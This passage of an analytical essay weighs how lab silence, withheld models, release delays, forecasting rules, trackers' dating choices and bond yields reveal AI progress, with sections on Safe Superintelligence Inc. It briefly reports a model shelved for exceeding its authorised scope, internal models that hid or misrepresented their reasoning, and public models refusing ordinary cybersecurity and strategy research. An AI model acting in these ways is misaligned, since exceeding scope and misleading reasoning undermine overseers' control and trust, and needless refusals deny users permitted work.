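| Promised silence | 18 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 18/94, or about 19% |

If an ordinary lab stays silent, the chance that it has made an advance falls from 20% to 12.5%. For a lab that promised silence, the chance falls by less than a percentage point, because nearly all such labs stay silent whether or not they have made an advance.

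A lab's silence is some evidence against progress. Anyone who raises their estimate from 20% to 33% when a lab posts has to lower it when the lab doesn't, or the estimates for the hundred labs will no longer average 20%.

Silence can also be very strong evidence that a lab has no advance. If only 5% of labs with an advance stayed silent, the chance that a silent lab had one would fall to 1 in 57. The real rate must be close to 5% for some claims. A popular product can hardly go unnoticed, so silence is nearly conclusive evidence that a lab doesn't have one. It is much weaker evidence that the lab has no new method.

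### Reasons to keep quiet

Labs have at least five reasons to withhold an advance: to keep it from rivals, to prevent harm, to save computing power, to avoid or satisfy regulators, and because they don't need the revenue.

Secrecy is the easiest to document. OpenAI's perplexity scores were private until November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI therefore kept the scores private during the months when they were improving fastest. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to OpenAI.

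Outsiders may have missed less than this suggests. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) points out that the jump fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March Brockman had described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. Attentive readers could have known that something had improved, but not by how much.

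OpenAI's rivals then came under pressure to publish their own scores. When Anthropic didn't do so at once, Zvi suggested that securities law might be the reason, since the company had just sold shares to the public, and that outsiders would probably have to wait until its quiet period ended on December 14. But on December 4, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. Zvi's explanation was sensible, but people can think of a respectable motive for almost any silence, so being able to think of one shouldn't count for much.

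Motives for silence also matter only if they affect labs with an advance differently from labs without one. A lab with no need for revenue can stay silent whether or not its research is going well. Secrecy and safety are different because they give a lab a reason to stay silent only when it has something valuable or dangerous to hide. If these motives were so strong that 80% of labs with an advance stayed silent, against 70% of the others, silence would raise the chance of an advance from 20% to 22%. This requires successful labs to be quieter than unsuccessful ones, as some admirers of secretive labs seem to assume, but unsuccessful labs have the strongest reason to publish nothing because they have no advance to report.

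### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and that its business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure.

Safe Superintelligence has been very secretive. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2025, the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn and required job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Sutskever had told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb" and that it showed early signs of promise.

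As of November 14, 2026, SSI had released no model, product, API, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has published several forecasts about SSI. One of them, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), puts SSI's staff at roughly 50 and adds up its funding:

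| Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

That makes about $8 billion. If each of the 50 employees cost $2 million a year, which is a guess, salaries would total $100 million a year and the money would last 80 years. Computing power will use it up much faster, but SSI plainly doesn't need customers soon.

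SSI is one of the labs that promised silence. On the invented numbers, its 29 months without a release should lower an observer's estimate of the chance of an advance from 20% to about 19%. Applying the figures for ordinary labs afresh in each of those months would put the chance below one in 40 million. That would be a mistake, because a company that meant to stay quiet in its first month probably still meant to in its second.

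SSI's promise has weakened a little, however. Sutskever said in late 2025 that even a direct attempt at superintelligence would include a gradual release. If SSI becomes more open to showing intermediate work, its silence should count more heavily against it.

### What Nvidia saw

SSI did show its research to one outsider, Nvidia, which invested after "obtaining rare access," according to SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). The deal also gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest hardware, which should increase its computing power tenfold. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up."

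Delay or silence could mean that a lab has a good idea but too little computing power to demonstrate it, or that its idea works only on a small scale. Nobody can tell which until someone trains the larger model.

Nvidia employs people who can judge AI research, so its $5 billion investment in SSI is some evidence that SSI's ideas are good. But Nvidia also sells the hardware that SSI will need. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* says Nvidia will probably recover its investment through SSI's purchases of graphics processors. Nvidia had also invested in nine of twelve well-funded AI labs without products, according to a table in GeekWire, so its backing alone doesn't distinguish SSI from most of the others. The size of the investment is more informative, because only one of the other eleven labs had raised as much as $5 billion from all its investors together.

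The investment is therefore some evidence that SSI has promising research, and better evidence than Sutskever's remark, although the public still doesn't know what Nvidia saw.

### Forecasts of SSI's first release

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes reported the rumour along with a claim that the model could update its own weights as it read, which would let it keep learning after training. A researcher in Toronto hinted on X that he had already used the model. SSI said nothing, and no launch followed.

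In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38%. It later cut this to 8%, and by mid-November to 5%. Some of the drop reflects the shorter time left in the year. The missed launch is strong evidence against Baker's rumour but hardly any against SSI's research, because the company had never named a date.

FutureSearch also forecast what form SSI's first public release would take by the end of 2028. Its two pages on the question give different runs of the forecast, and the newer figures come from *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

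| First public release by the end of 2028 | November run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 42% |
| Research publication or demo | 29% | 30% |
| Hosted model or API | 24% | 21% |
| Enterprise or government deployment | 5% | 4% |
| Consumer product | 4% | 3% |

The runs differ by at most four percentage points, but they come from one forecaster using much the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't confirm either.

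FutureSearch expects SSI to come under pressure to show something, because it needs to keep talented staff and justify the investment. It considers a publication or demo most likely, since SSI could signal progress that way without giving anyone a model. In the November run, the chance that SSI's first release includes a model outsiders can use is only 33%, the sum of the last three rows. Even if SSI shows something, outsiders may have only a description to check.

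The percentages concern what SSI will show the public, which may not reflect what it achieves. A lab could publish a paper even after running out of ideas, or succeed without publishing anything. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031 without showing the public anything before then.

### Valuable labs without products

Investors have also funded other labs with nothing to sell. Before Nvidia invested in SSI, Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, counted twelve of them for GeekWire. Together they had raised about $30 billion, and investors valued them at about $127 billion. Etzioni calls them "Virgin Unicorns" and argues that investors are paying for the founders' CVs. One investor said a meeting with Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab was the most absurd pitch they had sat through, because she couldn't answer questions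 about what she was building.

Etzioni compares these labs with companies that raised large sums on their founders' reputations. Magic Leap, which made augmented-reality headsets, raised $3.5 billion over nine years and then shipped a product that flopped. Quibi, a video service, raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months. Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology.

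These examples show that famous founders and patient investors don't guarantee success. Etzioni picked them because they had failed, so they can't show how often such companies fail. Quibi also had no research problem to solve, so its failure is weak evidence about a lab that has one.

His comparison with biotechnology is better, though it supports both doubt and patience. Drug development takes about a decade, and a long period without revenue is normal. A drug that hasn't yet entered human trials has less than a 10% chance of reaching the market. Yet a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that they had created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders, even though more than half had failed.

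Biotech investors usually release money in stages, as the company meets scientific milestones, while the AI labs got their money in a few large rounds. Milestones would give investors regular evidence of progress even if the public never saw it. A lab with no milestones to meet can go for years without having to show results to anyone.

The case for patience rests mostly on OpenAI, which went seven years without a consumer product before releasing ChatGPT. An investor who gave up on it in 2021 would have missed a very large return. Etzioni says Anthropic also looked like a Virgin Unicorn in 2022.

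OpenAI's history is a reason to be patient with a lab, but not to trust one that stays silent. Before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had published papers on three generations of GPT, and programmers had been paying to use its models through an API for more than two years. Anthropic had also published research in 2022, so outsiders didn't have to infer either lab's progress from its founders' CVs. Even Thinking Machines, one of Etzioni's twelve, published the experiment on repeated answers described earlier and released a tool for training models. SSI has made far less public than any of these labs.

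If only one of the twelve labs succeeds and investors want ten times their money, that lab has to become worth about $1.3 trillion. Investing in the labs could be a reasonable gamble even if each one will probably fail. Investors could therefore value SSI at $32 billion while thinking that it most likely has nothing.

### Finished models that labs held back

A lab can publish a lot while withholding its best model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said at the time that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

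In the autumn of 2022, Anthropic had a usable chatbot but was holding it back because the company was ahead, so anyone judging Anthropic by its products would have concluded that it had none. A lab with this policy releases a model only once the release no longer shows how far ahead the lab was.

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

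OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 suggests a lack of progress towards a useful product, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI had stopped making progress on capability. It also doesn't show that GPT-6.1 was much more capable than the version already on sale, because a weaker model can ignore its limits too.

Other delays may have more ordinary explanations. Google, for instance, was already behind its rivals when Gemini 3.5 Pro ran late. Unless the lab explains a delay, outsiders can't tell whether the model isn't good enough or is too dangerous to release.

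### How far ahead the unreleased models are

On November 24, 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the labs could release these models safely and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

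The accounts of these twenty-four sources are better evidence than a launch announcement, because they describe a problem that the sources' employers would have to solve before selling the models. Twenty-four people are also less likely to be mistaken than one. But people in the same internal debates hear the same claims from the same colleagues, so their accounts aren't twenty-four independent observations.

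Mills attributes the description "far more powerful" to her sources, but gives no benchmark score, number of months or model name to measure it by. The public examples she cites are the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and safety incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. These can't establish an average lead across many kinds of work. The mathematical results were also selected, and the Riemann proof involved an expert collaborator.

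In their replies, the companies didn't say how large the gap was either. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an unreleased model, so it gives a rough idea of the gap between released and internal models. Zvi reads it as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the internal model. But we can't tell from a gap in perplexity how much better the internal model would be at a job.

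The other chart comes from METR's review of Anthropic and suggests a much smaller gap, at least for some models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, notes that two unreleased Anthropic models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress:

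1.65 / 29 × 52 ≈ 3 weeks

But dprkay assumes that the models with matching dates are different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison measures the difference between those versions and leaves out how far a newer generation is ahead of the models on sale. Mills's sources may have been thinking of newer models, or of a few fields where the lead is much larger than an average score would show, so "far more powerful" and "three weeks" could both be accurate.

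### From training to release

The known delays between training and release run from a couple of months to about a year.

| Model | Inside the lab | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Trained in spring 2022 | March 2023 | 9 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained in early 2024 | June 2024, updated in October | 2 to 9 months |
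| o3 | Announced in December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos | In use by staff on February 24, 2026 | None by late June 2026 | Over 4 months |

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier but didn't say which of the two versions he meant. The starting points also differ from row to row, since a lab can begin using a model well before or after it counts the training as finished. For o3, OpenAI released a different version from the one it had announced.

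Mythos is also hard to date because the length of its delay depends on what counts as a public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, put the delay at more than four months and ongoing. If the short-lived release of Fable 5 in June counts, the delay was about three and a half months.

Five models are too few to establish a trend, and their delays show no sign of having grown longer since 2022. But the amount of unseen progress during a delay of the same length has probably grown. A four-month delay covers about 5 points of progress at the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic once estimated for its earlier models, and nearly 10 points at 28.8 points a year.

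*Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026, extends this argument with projections of how much AI will speed up software research. Its guess is that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. With a three-month lag, people inside a lab would get 1.4 times as much help from AI as outsiders in June 2028 (2.8 times normal speed against 2), but about nine times as much by February 2029 (84 against 9). These figures depend on a forecast of explosive progress, and according to the essay, they probably overstate the gap for outsiders who do other kinds of work. The general point holds as long as progress keeps speeding up.

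### Why the gap could widen

The same essay lists five ways in which outsiders could fall further behind, and puts the most worrying ones at the top:

- The lab never releases its best model, or gives it only to a few partners.
- The lab releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
- The public version refuses work that the internal version would do.
- Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as the staff do.
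- Only the staff can train the model further for their own tasks.

The essay predicted that refusals wouldn't matter much, but several researchers who replied had already run into them. One who studies how to control AI systems said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for that work. Another said Fable often blocked ordinary strategy research. Outsiders who test a model that refuses such work will underestimate the lab's capabilities.

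The essay also called it plausible, with a chance of perhaps 10%, that models at the level of Mythos would be the last that anyone could buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. One reader had objected that labs could hardly keep their revenue growing without selling better models, and so far the need for revenue seems to have kept the releases coming. A lab could still keep its largest model private and sell smaller ones trained on that model's answers, which would bring in money without revealing how good the largest one is.

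Safety rules may widen the gap too. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act could hold up public access while development continues, as export controls did with Fable. If staff can use a model to build its successor while outsiders wait, delaying only the release leaves the public further behind. The essay advises against delaying a release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. It acknowledges that rivals can use a released model to speed up their research and that criminals can misuse it.

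How much these laws have actually delayed releases is a separate question. The best evidence comes from comparing countries.

### Delays in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all.

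| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 11% delayed or withheld | 7% |
| Meta | About 26% | About 15% |

There were 68 cases, which matches the two percentages only if a model that was late in both places counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

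GovAI's figure of 56 is best treated as approximate. GovAI worked out the causes from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that a product isn't finished. The report also hasn't gone through formal peer review.

These cases are useful for judging a lab's progress because Americans could already use the model, so its capability isn't in doubt. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, while the model ranked highest on Epoch's index. A European who looked only at the app could have thought that Anthropic was behind its rivals when it was ahead. A European programmer wouldn't have made this mistake, because the API opened in the US and Europe at the same time.

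Such delays were becoming rarer. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late, but it found several models, including Claude Mythos, that were restricted to selected organisations worldwide. It now thinks that US national security concerns may keep more models from Europeans than European regulation does.

GovAI could count these delays because each model had a US release date to compare with. Nobody has a list of the models that labs trained but did not release anywhere.

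## How forecasters, trackers and investors use disclosures

Forecasters who predict when a lab will build general AI have to agree beforehand on what would settle the question, since they may never see the model. People who compile databases of models have to choose which models to include and what date to give each one. Investors don't need to write down rules, but researchers can look for their judgments in market prices.

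### What would settle a forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about the first general AI. In an early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human
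- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

Somebody can settle the question by demonstrating such a system, or its developers can settle it with a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. The answer is the date on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report first described the system. If people disagree about whether the system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

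Nobody outside the lab has to be able to use the system. The current title is about when it will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which also requires an announcement but not a release.

The harder question has a similar title but a much stricter Turing test. The test lasts two hours, and the judges can send images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction market that copies the question and its criteria.

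FutureSearch has a stricter rule about evidence. One of its questions is when SSI will have a frontier-class model. SSI could show that it has one by opening an API that outsiders can test and placing in the top five on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Credible reporting, together with an independent expert's assessment, could also establish that an internal model is as good as the best of its time.

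FutureSearch doesn't count Nvidia's endorsement of SSI as an assessment of this kind, because it came from an investor and concerned a line of research, not a finished model.

FutureSearch's other questions about SSI need less evidence to resolve. One is about when the company will release a model. Another is about what form its first public release will take, and a research publication or a demo would count.

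### One report, four answers

Suppose SSI releases only a detailed report on a model that passes all four of Metaculus's tests and beats every public model on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks. On a plain reading, the report settles two of the four questions.

| Question | Does the report settle it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first general AI (easier version, early wording) | Yes, if SSI's statement is credible | Nothing |
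| FutureSearch: when SSI releases a model | No | A model outsiders can use |
| FutureSearch: form of SSI's first public release | Yes, as a research publication | Nothing |
| FutureSearch: when SSI has a frontier-class model | Not yet | Credible reporting and an independent expert's assessment |

A forecast that general AI will arrive in a given year is compatible with a forecast that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) will release no model that year. A headline such as "forecasters expect general AI in 2027" leaves out whether anyone outside the lab that built it could try it.

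If SSI later sold a version that failed one of the four tests, as OpenAI sold a version of o3 that scored below the one it had announced, people would argue about whether Metaculus had settled its question too early. If SSI built the same model but didn't disclose it, all four questions would stay open, so a forecast of when general AI will arrive depends partly on when a lab discloses it.

Forecasts can also include dates that have already passed. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus gave a median of September 3, 2027 for the easier question, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. About a quarter of the probability was on past dates. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. Others may think a qualifying system already exists and nobody has ruled on it yet. Under the early wording, experts can decide later that a system qualified, and the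 question then resolves to the date the system was first described publicly.

Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. Such questions are usually easy to settle, but they measure what a company is willing to claim. If the question had been about GPT-6 Astra, forecasters would have had to argue over whether "Welcome to the AGI era" counted as a claim that the model was AGI.

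### When the lab supplies the answer

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked people at the end of 2024 to predict where several measures of AI would stand a year later. The labs would report many of the results, so the survey needed rules about which ones to accept.

OpenAI reported that o3 solved 71.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the score because, by their account, it was based on the best of five attempts at each problem. They accepted only results from a single attempt, because a programmer fixing a real bug usually can't see the hidden tests that would identify the best of several attempts.

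They treated o3's FrontierMath score differently, listing it as 24% with an asterisk because they didn't know what the run had cost and had to interpolate between their estimates for o3 and for human mathematicians.

Some questions depended on OpenAI's own risk ratings. For example, respondents predicted whether the company would rate any of its models "High" for persuasion by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped persuasion from it, so the question could no longer be answered. A forecast tied to a lab's reporting depends on the lab continuing to report in the same form.

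The organisers also missed a disclosure. They told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and reported 45%, so respondents started from a figure ten points too low.

### What trackers list

Unlike a forecaster, who needs a rule for one event, a tracker needs a rule that covers thousands of models. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes a model if it improved on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, had clear historical importance, was heavily used, or was very expensive to train.

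A model can get onto this list through a paper that few people outside research have heard of, or through a popular product with no paper. The count therefore mixes new methods, capable models and successful products. The count for a given year also tends to rise later, because a paper may need years to reach 1,000 citations. A model that a lab never mentions can't qualify, however good it is.

Which country appears to be ahead in AI can depend on whether one counts models or papers. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, which uses Epoch's database, credited American institutions with 40 notable models in 2024 and Chinese ones with 15. It also found that China published more AI papers than any other country, about 23% of the world's total in 2023. Both counts can be right because China has far more people writing papers, while most of the companies that train the largest models are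 American.

### Four ways to prepare the same scores

Trackers who plot capability over time also have to decide which releases become points on the chart. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared their data in four ways to see whether the choice mattered. An invented set of releases shows how they differ:

| Day | Model | Score | Sets a record? | Main numbered release? |
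|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | A Plus | 104 | Yes | No |
| 120 | B | 103 | No | Yes |
| 180 | C | 112 | Yes | Yes |

**Record-setting releases.** The chart has A, A Plus and C. B drops out because a better model was already available.

Epoch's chart includes releases A, B and C but leaves out minor variants such as A Plus. This version covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so DeepSeek does not appear.

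**Daily maximum.** Every day gets the best score available so far. On day 150 that is still 104.

A daily interpolated series gives every day a value on a straight line between one record and the next. If the records are 104 on day 60 and 112 on day 180, the value on day 150 is 104 + (90/120) × 8 = 110.

The daily maximum can make progress look faster when labs are only releasing models more often. Suppose the technology improves by one point a month. If a new model comes out every six months, the best available model is on average three months old, so the daily maximum runs about 3 points behind the technology. If labs switch to monthly releases, it runs only half a point behind. During the switch, the daily maximum rises 2.5 points more than the technology improves.

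Interpolation removes this effect, but it counts progress before outsiders could use it. On day 150, no model on the market could score 110. Interpolation also requires the next record, so it can't describe the period since the latest one.

Epoch tested eight curves on each dataset, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

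Progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

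These conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data, but the choice of benchmark mattered more. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are unusually easy to train on. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs haven't concentrated on that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of data on older models for that benchmark, so it could have missed a change.

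### Which date to use

All four methods date a model by its release, which can change the slope of a trend as well as its position. Take two more invented models:

| Model | Score | Training finished | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Y | 152 | January 2026 | July 2026 |

The lab gained 12 points in 12 months when measured by training date, and in 16 months, or 9 points a year, when measured by release date. A forecaster who extends these trends to a score of 164 gets January 2027 from the training dates and November 2027 from the release dates.

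Those two forecasts are ten months apart, although neither model was held for more than six months before release. The delay grew from two months to six, and extrapolating from release dates assumes it will grow by another four. If the delay were the same for every model, both lines would have the same slope, and one would sit to the right of the other. If labs started to shorten the delay, release dates would make progress look faster than it was.

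Training dates are better for estimating what a lab can do, but labs rarely publish them, so most trackers have little choice but to use release or announcement dates. Release dates are better for estimating what a lab's customers can do. Announcement dates are easy to find but risky to use, because a lab may announce one version and sell another, as OpenAI did with o3.

### The survey around o3

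Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, which allowed an unplanned comparison between people who responded before the announcement and those who responded after it.

The later forecasts were generally more optimistic about what AI would be able to do. The clearest case is FrontierMath, on which the best score had been 2%. The median early respondent expected a best score at the end of 2025 below the 24% that the survey credited to o3 before the end of 2024. Later respondents forecast much higher scores.

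People also became more optimistic about RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, although the survey's list of the best scores at the end of 2024 included none from o3. They apparently took success on some benchmarks as evidence about others, which is reasonable if performance on all of them depends on one general ability.

Nobody assigned respondents to the early and later groups at random. The organisers recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks, and several well-known researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in followers with similar views. If half of the early respondents were optimists who predicted 60% and half were sceptics who predicted 20%, their average would be 40%. If three quarters of the later respondents were optimists, the average would rise to 50% without anybody changing their mind.

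A different mix of respondents can't easily explain the whole change on FrontierMath, because late respondents could see the reported 24% and would have had to reject that report to predict a lower score for the end of 2025. It is harder to tell on the other benchmarks. The organisers could have found out by asking the early respondents again in January.

The later group was also reacting in part to a description of a version of o3 that customers couldn't buy. The version they eventually got scored far lower on FrontierMath than the one described. That doesn't make the higher forecasts wrong, since they concerned the best score from any model a year later.

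### Gato

A paper can change forecasts even without a product release. In May 2022 DeepMind published a paper on Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't release the model.

Metaculus already happened to have a question that measured the change in opinion. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict what the general AI forecast would be on that date. The question closed on April 26, about two weeks before Gato. The median answer was May 2035, with an even chance that the forecast would fall between May 2031 and October 2040. On July 1, the forecast was June 2030, nearly five years earlier than the median and outside that range.

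Other papers from that spring may account for some of the difference. But in the discussion under Jotto999's forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), David Johnston, who was forecasting on the Metaculus question, wrote that the news about Gato had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that could handle both language and games. He thought labs might be able to pass the individual tests long before anyone combined those abilities in one system. Gato showed that a leading lab was interested in combining them.

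In the same discussion Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with a complaint that Metaculus had reacted too strongly. He argued that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so the forecast should have moved earlier. He and Johnston may both be right. An expert could already have worked out most of what the paper showed was technically possible, but it also gave considerable evidence of what labs would choose to demonstrate, which the Metaculus question depends on.

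The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026 for the weaker kind of general AI. About a year earlier, the forecast had been October 2042. The question was still open in October 2026, nine months after the predicted date.

This is weak evidence that AI has progressed more slowly than the forecasters expected. By 2026 labs' models had solved open problems in mathematics, so SAT questions can't have been the obstacle. Johnston's old doubt that a lab would gain much by proving its best model can also explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge seems more relevant.

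Both Metaculus medians moved again between July 26 and October 26, 2026. The median for the weaker kind went from August 23, 2028 to September 3, 2027, about one year earlier. The median for the stronger kind went from October 2032 to November 8, 2030, about two years earlier. During those three months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published its Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts. The medians can't show which of these disclosures, if any, persuaded forecasters.

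### Forecasts based on a report from inside a lab

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explains why its forecasts change, so it is easier to tell which disclosures matter to it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) brought forward the estimated arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

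Most of their reasons came from models that outsiders had tested. METR had improved its time horizon measure and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the trend looked faster. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5.

Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change alone reduces the number of doublings needed by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6, or a little over six months at his new rate. It rests on his personal judgment of the model, but anyone could try it.

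In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded instead to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. With AI at that level, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

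METR's estimate had a wide range, and a forecast that moves this much because of it will have to move back if the true figure is near the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues said they had rushed the post and might have made modelling errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He asked whether people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe them.

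Kokotajlo had made the same complaint about Gato, but it is weaker here. METR had seen evidence from inside Anthropic, so its report gave people who partly believed the labs good reason to believe them more. People who already accepted everything the labs said should have changed their views less, but still somewhat, because METR found faster progress than Anthropic had reported.

### Bond yields around model releases

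Market prices may show what people believe more reliably than Metaculus forecasts do, because investors lose money when they are wrong and forecasters lose only points. The most famous price move after a disclosure is the fall in Nvidia's shares following the release of DeepSeek-R1, but one event isn't enough to separate the effect of a disclosure from that of other news.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds instead of shares, averaging over many releases. A share in an AI company can rise because investors expect that company to earn more. A government bond pays the same whatever happens to AI, so its price depends mainly on how much people value future money compared with money now.

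A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond and holding it until it matures. The yield falls when the price rises. A promise of $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4% and $68.21 at 3.9%.

In the simplest theory, belief in transformative AI should push bond yields up. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they think AI may have killed them by then. They therefore want fewer bonds, so prices fall and yields rise.

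The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It found that long-term bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. An early version covered 15 releases from five labs, according to an MIT Sloan article. The article mistakenly says that bond prices fell; yields fell, so prices rose.

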